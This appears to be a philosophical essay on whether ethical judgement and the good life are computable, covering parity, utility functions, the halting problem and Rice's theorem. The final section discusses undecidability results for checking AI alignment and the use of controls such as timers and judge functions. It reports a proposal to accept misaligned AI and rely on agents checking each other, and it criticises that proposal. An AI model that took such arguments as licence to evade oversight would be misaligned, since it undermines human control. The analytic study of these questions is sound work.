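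If there are finitely many options, these two conditions are enough. We can score each option by counting how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. If someone would rather live in Lisbon than Leeds, and likes Leeds and Hull equally, Lisbon scores 3 and Leeds and Hull each score 2.

With infinitely many options, the two conditions may not be enough. For example, someone might care above all about how long they stay healthy, and about money only to break ties. A utility function would have to give each possible length of healthy life its own stretch of the number line, with room for different amounts of money, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would contain at least one fraction, but there are more possible lengths than fractions, so no utility function can represent these preferences. A continuity condition, which requires roughly that tiny changes in the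 options never abruptly reverse a preference, rules out such cases. Real computers store only finitely many digits, so for them completeness matters more than continuity.

Choices involving risk require more assumptions. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity in the probabilities, and independence, which means that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles with the same probability does not change which one the person prefers.

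Reward-based methods also usually value a course of events by adding up the rewards at each step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this makes it hard to express the value of keeping a promise, or of a life whose parts make sense together. A musician who struggles for ten years and then succeeds may have the same good and bad years as one who succeeds early and then fades. The two lives will get the same total unless the description of each year includes enough about the years before it. A utility function can avoid this by scoring whole histories, but it still requires complete preferences.

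### Two careers and a small improvement

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, with neither career seeming better. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the name "small-improvement argument" to a line of reasoning against the conclusion that the two careers are therefore equally good.

Let A be the legal career and B the musical one, and let A+ be the same legal career with an extra £1,000 a year. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the argument runs:

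1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

If a legal career and a musical career were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. For example, if both scored 50 and a raise of £1,000 a year brought the legal career to 51, the legal career would be better. But £1,000 a year does not seem enough to settle whether to be a lawyer or a musician.

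This pattern would also be a problem for a system that learns from people's choices. People do not always choose consistently, so such systems often assume that the odds of someone choosing x over y are e^(β(*u*(x) − *u*(y))), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose someone would choose A and B equally often, but A+ over A 95% of the time. The even split implies that A and B have the same utility, so the formula predicts that they would also choose A+ over B 95% of the time. If they still chose B about half the time, no utility function would fit all three results.

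Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work showing that some people's preferences are incomplete. They conclude that utility functions can at best approximate what people prefer.

### Parity and its rivals

Philosophers disagree about what makes the choice between the two careers hard. There are four main explanations.

| Explanation | How the careers compare | What could settle the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
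| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the person does not know which | More information |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better, because "better" has no sharp boundary here | A more precise meaning of "better" |
| Incomparability | No positive relation of value holds between them | Nothing about their relative merits |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | A commitment by the person, in Chang's view |

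Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that "on a par" is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

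Chang's argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap", so Chang cannot rely on a long series of small steps. If he is right, the two artists might still be comparable, but Chang's argument does not prove it.

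*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a draft paper by Chang (2025), uses a comparison of two teas to argue that ignorance doesn't explain every hard choice. You are the authority on how the teas taste to you now, so you have all the relevant information. Yet you might find neither the jasmine nor the rooibos tastier, and a slightly better jasmine might not change your mind. This is persuasive about tea, but a career lasts for decades and people often wrongly predict what they will enjoy, so ignorance could still explain why choosing a career is hard. Chang asks us to imagine knowing everything about two possible futures, one as a tax accountant and one as a lumberjack, and still finding that neither is better. Someone who thinks that every hard choice comes from ignorance will deny that this could happen.

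The British philosopher John Broome defends the explanation from vagueness in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those at the purple end definitely are not, and some in between are borderline cases. Broome thinks "better" is vague in the same way. His main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could either stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to join the Free French Forces. The student's choice resembles that of the woman with the ailing father.

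Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation. If it is vague whether a vehicle counts as a bus, we can decide that it does. But nobody should settle whether to take a child into foster care by flipping a coin between two definitions of the child's best interests. A defender of vagueness might answer that the stakes explain the difference, since we can have good reasons not to decide an important question arbitrarily even when it is vague.

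The dispute remains open. *How It All Relates*, Henrik Andersson's 2017 dissertation, argues that no hard case involves parity or incomparability, while *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. But the dispute matters less for P2 than it may seem. If hard cases come only from ignorance, a complete ranking exists and the argument from measurement fails. If they come from vagueness, a computer could rank the options under each precise meaning of "better" and report only the results that all the rankings share.

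### Chang's proposal for AI systems

Chang argues in a draft that current AI design makes two mistakes about value. One is to pursue something measurable instead of what we care about. Amazon wanted a recruitment system to find the best candidates, but the system looked for people who resembled successful past employees. Most of those employees were men, so it marked down CVs that mentioned, for example, captaining a women's chess club.

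The other mistake is to assume that two options must be equal if neither is better. A machine built on this assumption can only recommend one of them or suggest flipping a coin. Chang wants it to also be able to report a hard choice and hand the decision to a person.

She describes how this might work in hiring. Arun is very productive but a poor team player, while Bing is less productive but more creative and better in a team. The system rates them as on a par. The hiring committee then reviews both candidates and may commit itself, on behalf of the firm, to productivity. If it does, it informs the system, which increases the importance of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead without changing its other existing rankings. The new setting also affects how the system compares later candidates.

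The committee can also "drift", which means choosing Arun for his merits without committing to productivity as a value. The system then records the choice but continues to treat the pair as a hard case. If the committee falsely reports a commitment, the system will give productivity more weight than the committee does, so it will misjudge other candidates and present some hard choices as easy.

Chang expects such systems to be slower and less autonomous than current ones, and she accepts that they will be less useful in areas full of hard cases. This is a considerable drawback for anyone who wants advice about how to live, since her examples of hard choices include careers, partners and places to live. She and her collaborators were still developing the method when she wrote the draft, and she acknowledges many difficulties in building it. The philosopher Kit Fine was supplying the mathematics,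 which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of giving each option its own value.

Chang thinks a version of the framework would be worth having even if she is wrong about parity, as long as people's rankings are sometimes incomplete. She also concedes in a note that an AI might in principle be able to keep track of the measurable features that make something good, even if they formed an almost endless list of alternatives. She thinks this would be very hard, but a supporter of P2 could not accept that it might be possible.

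### Criteria that nobody can list or weigh

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more practical argument against a single scale. Someone buying a product may consider its sustainability, safety, attractiveness, price and reliability, the effort of getting it, and whether they want to support the seller, and the list could go on indefinitely. Even with only 24 criteria, Heylighen writes, nobody could determine exactly how safe or elegant the product is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. The criteria may also interact, like the ingredients in Stenseke's salad example. Heylighen concludes that in practical situations no algorithm could calculate the value of each option precisely and objectively.

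This is mainly about specification, though it sounds like P2. People buy things sensibly without an exact weight for safety, so a machine may not need one either. Heylighen accepts that programs may come to make better decisions than people, as long as we stop trying to program values into them explicitly. He thinks large language models already absorb many human values from their training text.

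Heylighen also calls any realistic utility function "physically uncomputable", meaning that a computer would have to consider more possibilities than it ever could. This is usually called intractability. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, too many for any machine to evaluate. But language models write 500-word answers every day, and Heylighen explains that they do this by choosing plausible next steps, without surveying every possible answer.

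Heylighen's account of evolution suggests an alternative to maximising one quantity. Animals judge their situation through many partly independent mechanisms, such as pain, taste and the monitoring of energy reserves, and he denies that these ever combine into one total. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he describes achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. A body needs both food and warmth, and extra food will not save someone who is freezing to death. This is a good objection to adding everything up, but a computer can also keep several quantities within limits, as a greenhouse controller does with temperature and humidity.

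### Preferences and the reasons behind them

A different objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to measure, even if they are complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference only ranks one option above another, and it is hard to predict what a person would want in a new situation without knowing the reason for the ranking.

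Two women may prefer to keep their jobs rather than move to care for their fathers. One loves her work, and the other fears that her father would control her. If each were offered a similar job in her father's city, the first might gladly move and the second might not. A system that had learned only their original preferences could not tell them apart.

Some preferences are also bad guides to what is valuable. Chang describes a narcissist who always puts himself first. Correcting his factual beliefs and removing his inconsistencies might leave his narcissism unchanged, so satisfying his preferences would not amount to serving human values, or perhaps even his own flourishing.

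Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under concepts such as helpfulness, beauty or health, then tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

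Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that alignment for AI systems should mean meeting the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. These are serious criticisms of current methods, but they do not support P2. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect computers to carry out their alternatives, and they suggest that language models may already approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts.

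### What a computer can do without a single scale

A computer can represent the two careers without deciding how they rank overall. Suppose the legal career scores 8 for income and 4 for enjoyment, the musical career scores 4 for income and 8 for enjoyment, and the raise increases the lawyer's income score to 8.5. We are unsure how much income matters, so we accept any weight for it from 0.4 to 0.6 and give the rest to enjoyment.

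| Career | Total if income has weight 0.4 | Total if income has weight 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: lawyer | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| A+: lawyer with a raise | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| B: clarinettist | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The better-paid legal career beats the original one at every acceptable weight. Neither legal career beats the musical one at every weight, and neither loses to it at every weight. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A program can find it by checking only the lowest and highest acceptable weights, because each career's total changes linearly between them. The program can still reject bad options, since a job that scored 3 on both counts would lose to all three careers at every weight.

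The example uses simple sums, but the method works with any finite collection of complete rankings, including rankings in which the considerations interact. The program reports that one option is better only if every ranking agrees. The result is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. The method does not show whether an unranked pair is on a par, incomparable or a borderline case, so a system that needed this distinction would have to learn it separately.

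Giving each option a range of values instead of a single number is less successful. The lawyer's range would be 5.6 to 6.4 without the raise and 5.8 to 6.7 with it. These ranges overlap, so they do not show that the raise is an improvement. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, offers a mathematical proof that representing values as intervals is incompatible with parity. But Rabinowicz notes that a list of numbers for each item might work even if a single number fails, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several other formats.

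Comparisons among a finite set of options are always computable, because a table can list every answer. Ten careers make 45 pairs, and the table can label each pair "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par". The general function that P2 concerns could still be uncomputable, but parity is no reason to think so, because it only adds a fourth possible answer to each comparison.

Some theorists have argued that a rational agent needs complete preferences because others can exploit an agent without them. Suppose someone has the better-paid legal career and exchanges it for the musical one, since neither is better. She then exchanges the musical career for the legal career at its original, lower pay, for the same reason. She ends up worse off than she started, although each step seemed permissible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option she likes less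 than one she has already turned down. A computer could easily follow this rule by keeping a record of its earlier choices.

The argument from measurement therefore counts against representing values as a single number, but not against computation. It still matters in practice, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system with a complete ranking might steer people towards particular careers before they have formed a preference.

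### Commitments that no prior fact settles

A defender of P2 can reply that reporting that a choice is hard is different from making it. In Chang's view, a person whose options are on a par can commit to one of them and thereby give it value it did not have before. If she commits to a life in music, music may become the better career for her. Before she commits, no fact settles which career is better for her, so there is no answer for a system to compute.

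Chang holds that the commitment has to be real. Even a machine that predicted people's commitments perfectly would have to wait for people to make them, because a prediction does not create the value. She thinks it is important for people to be in charge of their own values, even if they sometimes get things wrong.

This account of commitment is controversial. According to Andersson and Herlitz, Luke Elson argues in their collection that we can avoid such a radical view of agency by treating hard cases as vague. But even if Chang is right, her account does not support P2. Before the woman commits, the correct judgement is that the careers are on a par, and a system could return that judgement. Practical wisdom would not reveal a further answer at that stage, because Chang says that reasons cannot guide which commitment to make. After the woman commits, her commitment is another fact the system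 can take into account.

A critic could instead strengthen P4, the premise that alignment requires a system to produce these judgements, by requiring an aligned system to make the commitment as well. But even the wisest friend could not meet that requirement. A friend can help her see that both careers would be good and neither is better, but cannot commit to one for her.

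## What the halting problem shows about ethical judgement

Neither holism nor parity gives us reason to think that judgements about the good life are uncomputable in the strict sense. Some writers have looked for a reason in computability theory, starting from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

### Why no program solves the halting problem

The proof relies on the fact that a program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as input, as virus scanners do. A program can even take its own text as input.

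Suppose someone has written a program H that solves the halting problem. For any program and any input, H finishes and correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". We could then use H to write a new program, Q, which takes the text of any program P and works as follows:

1. Q runs H to find out whether P would stop if it ran on its own text.
2. If H outputs "stops", Q goes into an endless loop.
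3. If H outputs "runs forever", Q stops.

When Q runs on its own text, it either stops or runs forever. If it stops, H must have output "runs forever", so H was wrong. If it runs forever, H must have output "stops", so H was wrong again. But we assumed H is never wrong. Anyone who had H could easily write Q, so H cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because Q differs from every program along the diagonal of a table. Each row of the table below shows how one program behaves when it runs on the texts of three programs.

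| Program | On P1's text | On P2's text | On P3's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | stops | runs forever | stops |
| P2 | runs forever | runs forever | stops |
| P3 | stops | stops | stops |
| Q | runs forever | stops | runs forever |

Q does the opposite of P1 on P1's text, the opposite of P2 on P2's text, and so on. If the table listed every program, Q would have its own row and column, and in the cell where they met, Q would have to do the opposite of what Q does on its own text.

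In the 1936 paper that textbooks usually credit with this result, Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether any given program will ever print a given symbol. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that the word "halt" does not appear in Turing's paper. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since questions about printing are easy to translate into questions about stopping, and vice versa.

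Half of the halting problem is easy, because if a program stops, we can find that out by running it and waiting. But if it is still running after a year, we do not know whether it will stop tomorrow.

The theorem also does not imply that any particular program is beyond analysis. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, considers testers that are never wrong but sometimes output "I don't know". Every such tester must do this for infinitely many programs. But we could add the right answer for any one of those programs to the tester, so for every program there is some tester that answers correctly.

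### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns partial computable functions, the functions that programs compute. They are called "partial" because a program may run forever on some inputs and give no output.

Let C be any set of partial computable functions. By Rice's theorem, if an algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the function that program computes is in C, then C is either empty or contains all the partial computable functions.

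People often shorten Rice's theorem to "every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable." A property is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem* contrasts questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 150 symbols, with questions about its behaviour, such as whether it ever outputs an even number. An algorithm can answer the question about symbols, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can answer the one about even numbers for every program.

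The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could always detect whether a program answers "yes" to every question. For any program P and input y, we can write a new program that runs P on y and then, if P stops, answers "yes" to whatever question it was given. This new program answers "yes" to every question if P stops on y, and otherwise never answers. We could therefore use the algorithm to determine whether P stops on y, which no algorithm can do in every case. A similar construction works for every other non-trivial semantic property.

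### What a proof about ethics would need

The argument about the program that answers "yes" is a reduction, which is a mechanical way of translating every question of one kind into a question of another kind, so that the answer to the new question also answers the old one. To show in this way that ethical judgement is uncomputable, we would need a mechanical way to turn any program and input into a situation where the right thing to do depends on whether the program stops on that input.

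Showing that someone who could solve the halting problem could also answer ethical questions would not prove that ethical questions are uncomputable, because the same is true of addition, which is computable. We can easily write a program that stops if 2 + 2 = 4 and otherwise runs forever, so anyone who could solve the halting problem could check the sum by working out whether the program stops. The argument must instead show that someone who could answer ethical questions could use the answers to solve the halting problem.

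A different argument is that uncomputable problems far outnumber computable ones. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) explain in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that every program is a finite text, so we could in principle list all programs. But each set of texts gives rise to a yes-or-no problem, whether a given text belongs to the set, and there are too many sets to list. Most of these problems therefore have no algorithm. However, most also have no finite statement, so nobody could ever ask about them. The problems people care about are not a random sample, and many of them, such as sorting and addition, are computable.

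### A drone that might never decide

Passamonti begins by putting moral problems into a standard form. The agent must determine whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and the action must also be consistent with all the agent's earlier moral commitments. He takes the consistency requirement from the psychologists Paxton and Greene, who define moral reasoning as consciously checking a judgement against one's other commitments.

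The drone has three commitments: to destroy military targets, especially aircraft; to minimise collateral damage; and to respect international law. When civilians appear near the target, it has to apply these commitments again. Passamonti claims that no other machine could be certain that the drone will finish doing so, rather than strike by default.

This argument needs a reduction, and Passamonti does not provide one. He would have to show how to turn any program into a set of commitments and a proposed action, so that judging the action would reveal whether the program stops. His example has two options and three commitments, and he gives no reason to think that comparing them requires an endless search.

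Passamonti also describes the halting problem as if no machine could predict whether another will succeed on a given input. The theorem is only that no single machine can predict this correctly for every machine and input. A correct predictor exists for any particular drone, and engineers can design the drone so that one is easy to find. For example, they can add a timer that aborts the mission if the calculation takes longer than two seconds. Many neural networks perform a fixed number of operations for each output, so they cannot get stuck in an endless loop while producing one.

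Passamonti could reply that aborting because of a timer is no more a moral decision than striking by default. That may be true, but it is an objection to how the drone decides, and it would apply even if everyone knew that the drone's program always stops.

Passamonti limits his conclusion to machines that infer moral principles from data, because people cannot read what such machines have learned. But the halting problem is equally undecidable for programs that people write by hand, so it cannot justify this limit. He also assumes that a human operator would always make a new decision, even if only to continue. He gives no argument for this, and people sometimes hesitate until it is too late.

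### A guard who has to judge a program

Englert and colleagues come much closer to what is needed. They describe four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley. In the first version, every option harms someone. In the second, a woman seems about to send the trolley towards some workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her, but she is about to change her mind. In the third, she pulls the lever, but it is jammed with rust. Shooting her would do needless harm in both the second and third versions, but a person could easily make that mistake because they lack information.

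In the fourth version, the same woman wants to install new software to control the railway junction. She claims to have reformed and hands over the complete code. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train towards the workers, and otherwise release her and let her install it. Each case has one right choice, the guard has all the relevant information, and the software is deterministic. Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the right choice in every such case, even if the software is certain to finish its calculations quickly.

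Their proof translates halting questions into questions about railway software:

1. Take any program B and any input y.
2. Write control software that, when it receives a string of *n* signals, runs B on y for *n* steps.
3. If B stops within those steps, the software directs the next train towards the workers. If not, it keeps the train on a safe track.

The software always finishes quickly because it runs B for only *n* steps. It is dangerous if B would eventually stop on y, because some string of signals is long enough to give B time to stop, and it is safe if B would never stop. A robot that always made the right choice about the engineer would therefore solve the halting problem.

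This reduction is valid, and we can adapt it to the good life. Suppose the woman with the ailing father should keep her job if an automatic alarm will always call for help when he falls, and should otherwise move near him. Like the railway software, the alarm's software could be written to fail only if some program eventually stops. No algorithm would then give the right advice for every possible alarm. If judgements about the good life include all such cases, then P2, the premise that no algorithm produces these judgements, is true in its strict form.

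However, the difficulty comes entirely from the software. The guard's moral rule is simply to release the engineer if and only if her program is safe. Asking whether an oven's software will ever burn a cake raises a similar problem for baking. By this standard every practical subject is uncomputable, so the result does not support the idea that ethics is special. Defenders of P2 think the difficult part is weighing considerations against each other, which the guard does not have to do.

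The example also relies on a strict idea of acting rightly. Many philosophers distinguish between what would be best given all the facts and what is reasonable given what one can find out. A sensible guard who could not tell whether the software was safe would refuse to install it and release the engineer, but Englert and colleagues do not allow this option.

They recommend something similar themselves for real machines. Manufacturers would have to supply the software, a specification, and a proof that the software meets the specification. A computer could check the proof, because checking a finished proof is computable even when finding one is not. The disadvantage is that we would sometimes have to reject safe software because nobody had proved it safe.

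It also matters that the string of signals can be any length. If the junction could receive at most 100 signals, each either on or off, there would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible strings. The guard could in principle test them all, so the problem would be decidable but intractable.

Englert and colleagues apply their result to drones that must destroy a convoy of driverless vehicles if and only if terrorists have tampered with its software. They worry that a government could misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable exception". This would be a bad excuse, because the theorem implies only that every algorithm fails in some cases, not that any particular failure was unavoidable.

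### Goodness defined as uncomputability

Baek begins with free will. A cat that sees a rat runs its "program" and chases it, but a person who sees a doughnut can notice the impulse to eat it and decide not to. Baek thinks this ability to step back from our own mental activity makes us free for the same reason that the halting problem is uncomputable.

He therefore defines a good action as an arbitrary Turing machine. He defines a bad action, roughly, as a machine that purports to solve the halting problem, because such an action treats a free person as predictable. He then applies Rice's theorem and concludes that an algorithm can decide that a bad action is bad, but not that a good action is good.

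Baek uses this difference to explain a puzzle in population ethics. Many people think we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone who would be happy. In his view, this is because we can predict misery but not the kind of benefit that makes a life worth living.

The argument fails because it treats "arbitrary" as a description of certain machines. The word is a quantifier, like "every", and indicates how many things a statement covers. For example, "an arbitrary even number is divisible by two" means that every even number is divisible by two. The University of Basel's *Rice's Theorem* uses the word in this normal mathematical way when it introduces "an arbitrary subset" of the computable functions, with two exceptions, so the theorem holds for any other subset we choose.

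Baek comes close to this in a note, where he explains "arbitrary" as "whatever you want". But he also calls it almost a psychological term, and says that if he is thinking of an arbitrary number, nobody else can know which it is. If he is thinking of 7, our not knowing that doesn't make 7 a special kind of number.

Every Turing machine is a specific machine, and we can choose any of them as our arbitrary example. So if being arbitrary makes a machine good, either all machines are good or none are. In both cases the property is trivial, and Rice's theorem does not apply to trivial properties. A program that gives every machine the same answer, "good" in the first case and "not good" in the second, would always be correct.

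Rice's theorem is also a problem for Baek's claim about bad actions. Suppose that a machine's badness depends on what it does, and that some machines are bad while others are not. Badness is then a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it. Baek avoids this by treating a bad action as one specific machine, which an algorithm could recognise from its text. But there are many bad actions, and infinitely many texts can produce the same behaviour.

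Defining a good action as one that no algorithm can predict would not repair the argument, because the claim that no algorithm can predict good actions would then only repeat the definition. The definition is also strange, because a father who makes his daughter breakfast every morning is no less good for being predictable, and McDowell thinks that we can rely on a kind person to act kindly.

### Finite sets of cases

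One objection applies to every attempt to prove that ethical judgement is uncomputable. A table can compute any function on a finite set of cases, as it could for the comparisons between careers. Valmari makes this point about the halting problem, noting that for any program size, some tester correctly answers every halting question up to that size. People will face only finitely many choices before the species dies out, so if those choices have right answers, a table of those answers exists in the mathematical sense.

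However, the table's existence does not help us write it. Valmari adds that we may not know which list of answers is right. If only a wise person could fill in the table, it would be a record of practical wisdom and not a substitute for it. The table would also be impossibly large. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ different texts of 1,000 characters, and many people would need more than 1,000 characters to describe their situation.

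A defender of P2 can make the stronger reply that the halting problem still limits what we can do with finite sets of programs, because longer programs require a longer tester. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, study "optimal" programming languages, in which programs are as short as in any other language, give or take a fixed number of symbols. Their results imply that a tester that is right about every program of up to *n* bits must itself be at least roughly *n* bits long.

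If ethics were like this, every finite set of cases would have a table of answers, but no fixed body of knowledge would be enough for all the cases still to come. This would fit Richard Holton's idea that every moral truth has a principle behind it but no finite set of principles explains them all. So far it is only an analogy, because the endless new difficulties in the railway guard reduction come from computer programs and not from human life.

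### Situations without a fixed description

Another reply to the objection about tables is that situations may have no fixed finite description. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, argues that abstractions are choices about which features of a situation to keep, and that these choices involve values. A description of the woman's situation might include her pension and her father's health, but also the way he spoke to her mother thirty years ago. Someone has to judge whether that is relevant before any algorithm can use it, and a table that matched descriptions with verdicts would not make that judgement.

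This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build such a system, but it does not help to prove that ethical judgement is uncomputable. Turing machines work on finite strings of symbols, so a function is strictly computable or uncomputable only once we have settled how to write down its inputs. If nobody can write situations down, the halting problem and Rice's theorem do not apply to them. In any case, a friend can often give the woman good advice after an evening's conversation, having heard only a finite number of words. A program could work from the same words and could also ask her questions.

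Mathematicians have extended computability theory to inputs that never end, where uncomputable functions are easy to find. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of adding 0.222… to 0.777… when the digits arrive one at a time. If both patterns continue, the sum is 0.999…, but a larger digit later on could cause a carry and make the sum begin with 1, so a program can't safely print the first digit while the patterns continue, however long it waits.

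An ethical judgement with an exact threshold would have the same problem. Suppose the woman should go if her father's chance of surviving the year is below one half, and stay otherwise. If his chance is exactly one half, a program that receives the number digit by digit may never be able to rule out that it is slightly lower. But this would affect only cases extremely close to the threshold, where the choice presumably matters least, and people cannot measure their fathers' chances to infinitely many digits either.

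### Whether a person would do better

A human guard who read the engineer's code would face the same unlimited range of signals as the robot, and no known method would let him judge every program correctly. Englert and colleagues state that they make no claim about what a human guard could do. Even if some philosophers are right that Gödel's theorems show the human mind can do things no machine can, it does not follow that a railway guard can solve the halting problem.

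If people cannot answer these questions, the reduction still proves that no algorithm can answer them all, so the strict form of P2 still holds. The problem is then with P4, the premise that a system is aligned to the good life only if it can produce the judgements in question. Under the strict form of P4, machines would have to meet a standard that we do not set for even the wisest people we know.

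The best reply is that a wise guard does not need to solve the halting problem, because he can realise that he can't be sure about the software and still find a decent way to treat the engineer. But a program can also detect that it has no answer, as Valmari's testers do when they output "I don't know", and then follow a cautious policy. Deciding whether caution means holding the engineer or releasing her takes judgement, but the halting problem gives us no reason to think that a machine could not make it.

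### Undecidable problems with many easy cases

An algorithm can fail on infinitely many inputs and still succeed on almost all of them. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved this for one common type of Turing machine, whose tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. The machine starts at the left end. If it tries to move past that end, it falls off the tape, and the computation ends but does not count as halting.

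A Turing machine has a list of internal states, with instructions for what to do in each. If we choose these instructions at random, each move is like a coin toss between left and right until the machine returns to a state it has already been in. A machine with many states is unlikely to repeat one soon, and a random walk that starts at the left end of the tape will, with probability 1, eventually step off it. So as the number of states grows, the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100%. An algorithm can identify these machines by running each one for no more steps than it has states.

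This does not mean the halting problem is nearly always easy in any useful sense. Hamkins and Miasnikov admit that their proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, and Bienvenu and colleagues still described that case as open in 2015. Bienvenu and colleagues also show that, for optimal programming languages, every algorithm for the halting problem fails on a share of programs that does not shrink to zero as the programs get longer.

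Valmari shows that the share of programs that are easy to judge depends on the programming language. He invents a language called SpaciousC++, in which a program stops immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Almost every program in this language is easy to judge, but the interesting ones are as hard as in ordinary C++.

Ethical choices could be similar. Most of the choices we could describe are trivial, such as which sock to put on first, so an algorithm might be right about 99.9% of them and still give terrible advice about leaving a job. A defender of P2 can therefore argue that whether a life goes well depends on the hard cases. This concern is reasonable, but it needs evidence about the questions people actually ask. Undecidability alone does not show that a machine would do badly on them.

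Even on the halting problem, machines do quite well with the kinds of programs people write. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several language models could predict whether each of 2,328 programs from an international software verification competition would stop on every possible input. The competition's scoring penalises overconfidence, since a correct answer earns at most 2 points, while wrongly predicting that a program always stops loses 32.

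Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. With this method, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025, would have come second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. The comparison is not exact, because the models and the specialised tools used different computing resources. The models also did worse on longer programs.

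The models were much worse at justifying their answers than at getting them right. When a model predicted that a program could run forever, it also had to prove this by describing an endless run in a form that another program could check. GPT-5 gave a valid proof for only about 41% of the programs that it correctly identified as able to run forever.

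## Whether a program can check that an AI system is aligned

A developer might build an AI system that gives good advice and still be unable to prove that it always will. Several papers use Rice's theorem to argue that no program can determine for every AI system whether it is aligned, and some conclude that alignment is therefore impossible.

### Why aligned systems could exist without a general checker

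Two statements are easy to confuse here:

- No algorithm can determine, for every possible AI system, whether it is aligned.
- No AI system can be aligned.

The first does not imply the second. Anyone can write a program that always answers "yes", although no algorithm can recognise every such program.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties that at least one program has. It therefore doesn't support the claim that no program can check whether any given AI system is aligned, unless an aligned system is possible.

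This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Rice's theorem to support the argument from P1 to P4. If that argument's conclusion is true, no AI system can be aligned to the good life, so the theorem does not apply to this kind of alignment.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, nevertheless conclude from undecidability that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable". Their earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), argues that a sufficiently general AI system will meet statements that are true but unprovable in its formal framework. It will then have to rely on heuristics or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable outcomes.

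But unpredictable behaviour need not be misaligned. A system that cannot prove a statement can report that it has no answer, without harming anyone. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues add that any set of controls on the system would also be incomplete. An incomplete control can still work. For example, a timer can switch a machine off after an hour without proving anything. Their mistake could have practical consequences, because they recommend accepting misalignment and relying on many AI agents with different goals to keep each other in check.

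### Checking against a given judge

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the first statement and explicitly rejects the second. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

They start with a judge function, a program that takes an input and a system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable and "false" if it is not. For example, the input might be the question from the woman with the ailing father, and the output might be the system's advice. The judge must reject at least one output, and for every input it must accept at least one. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

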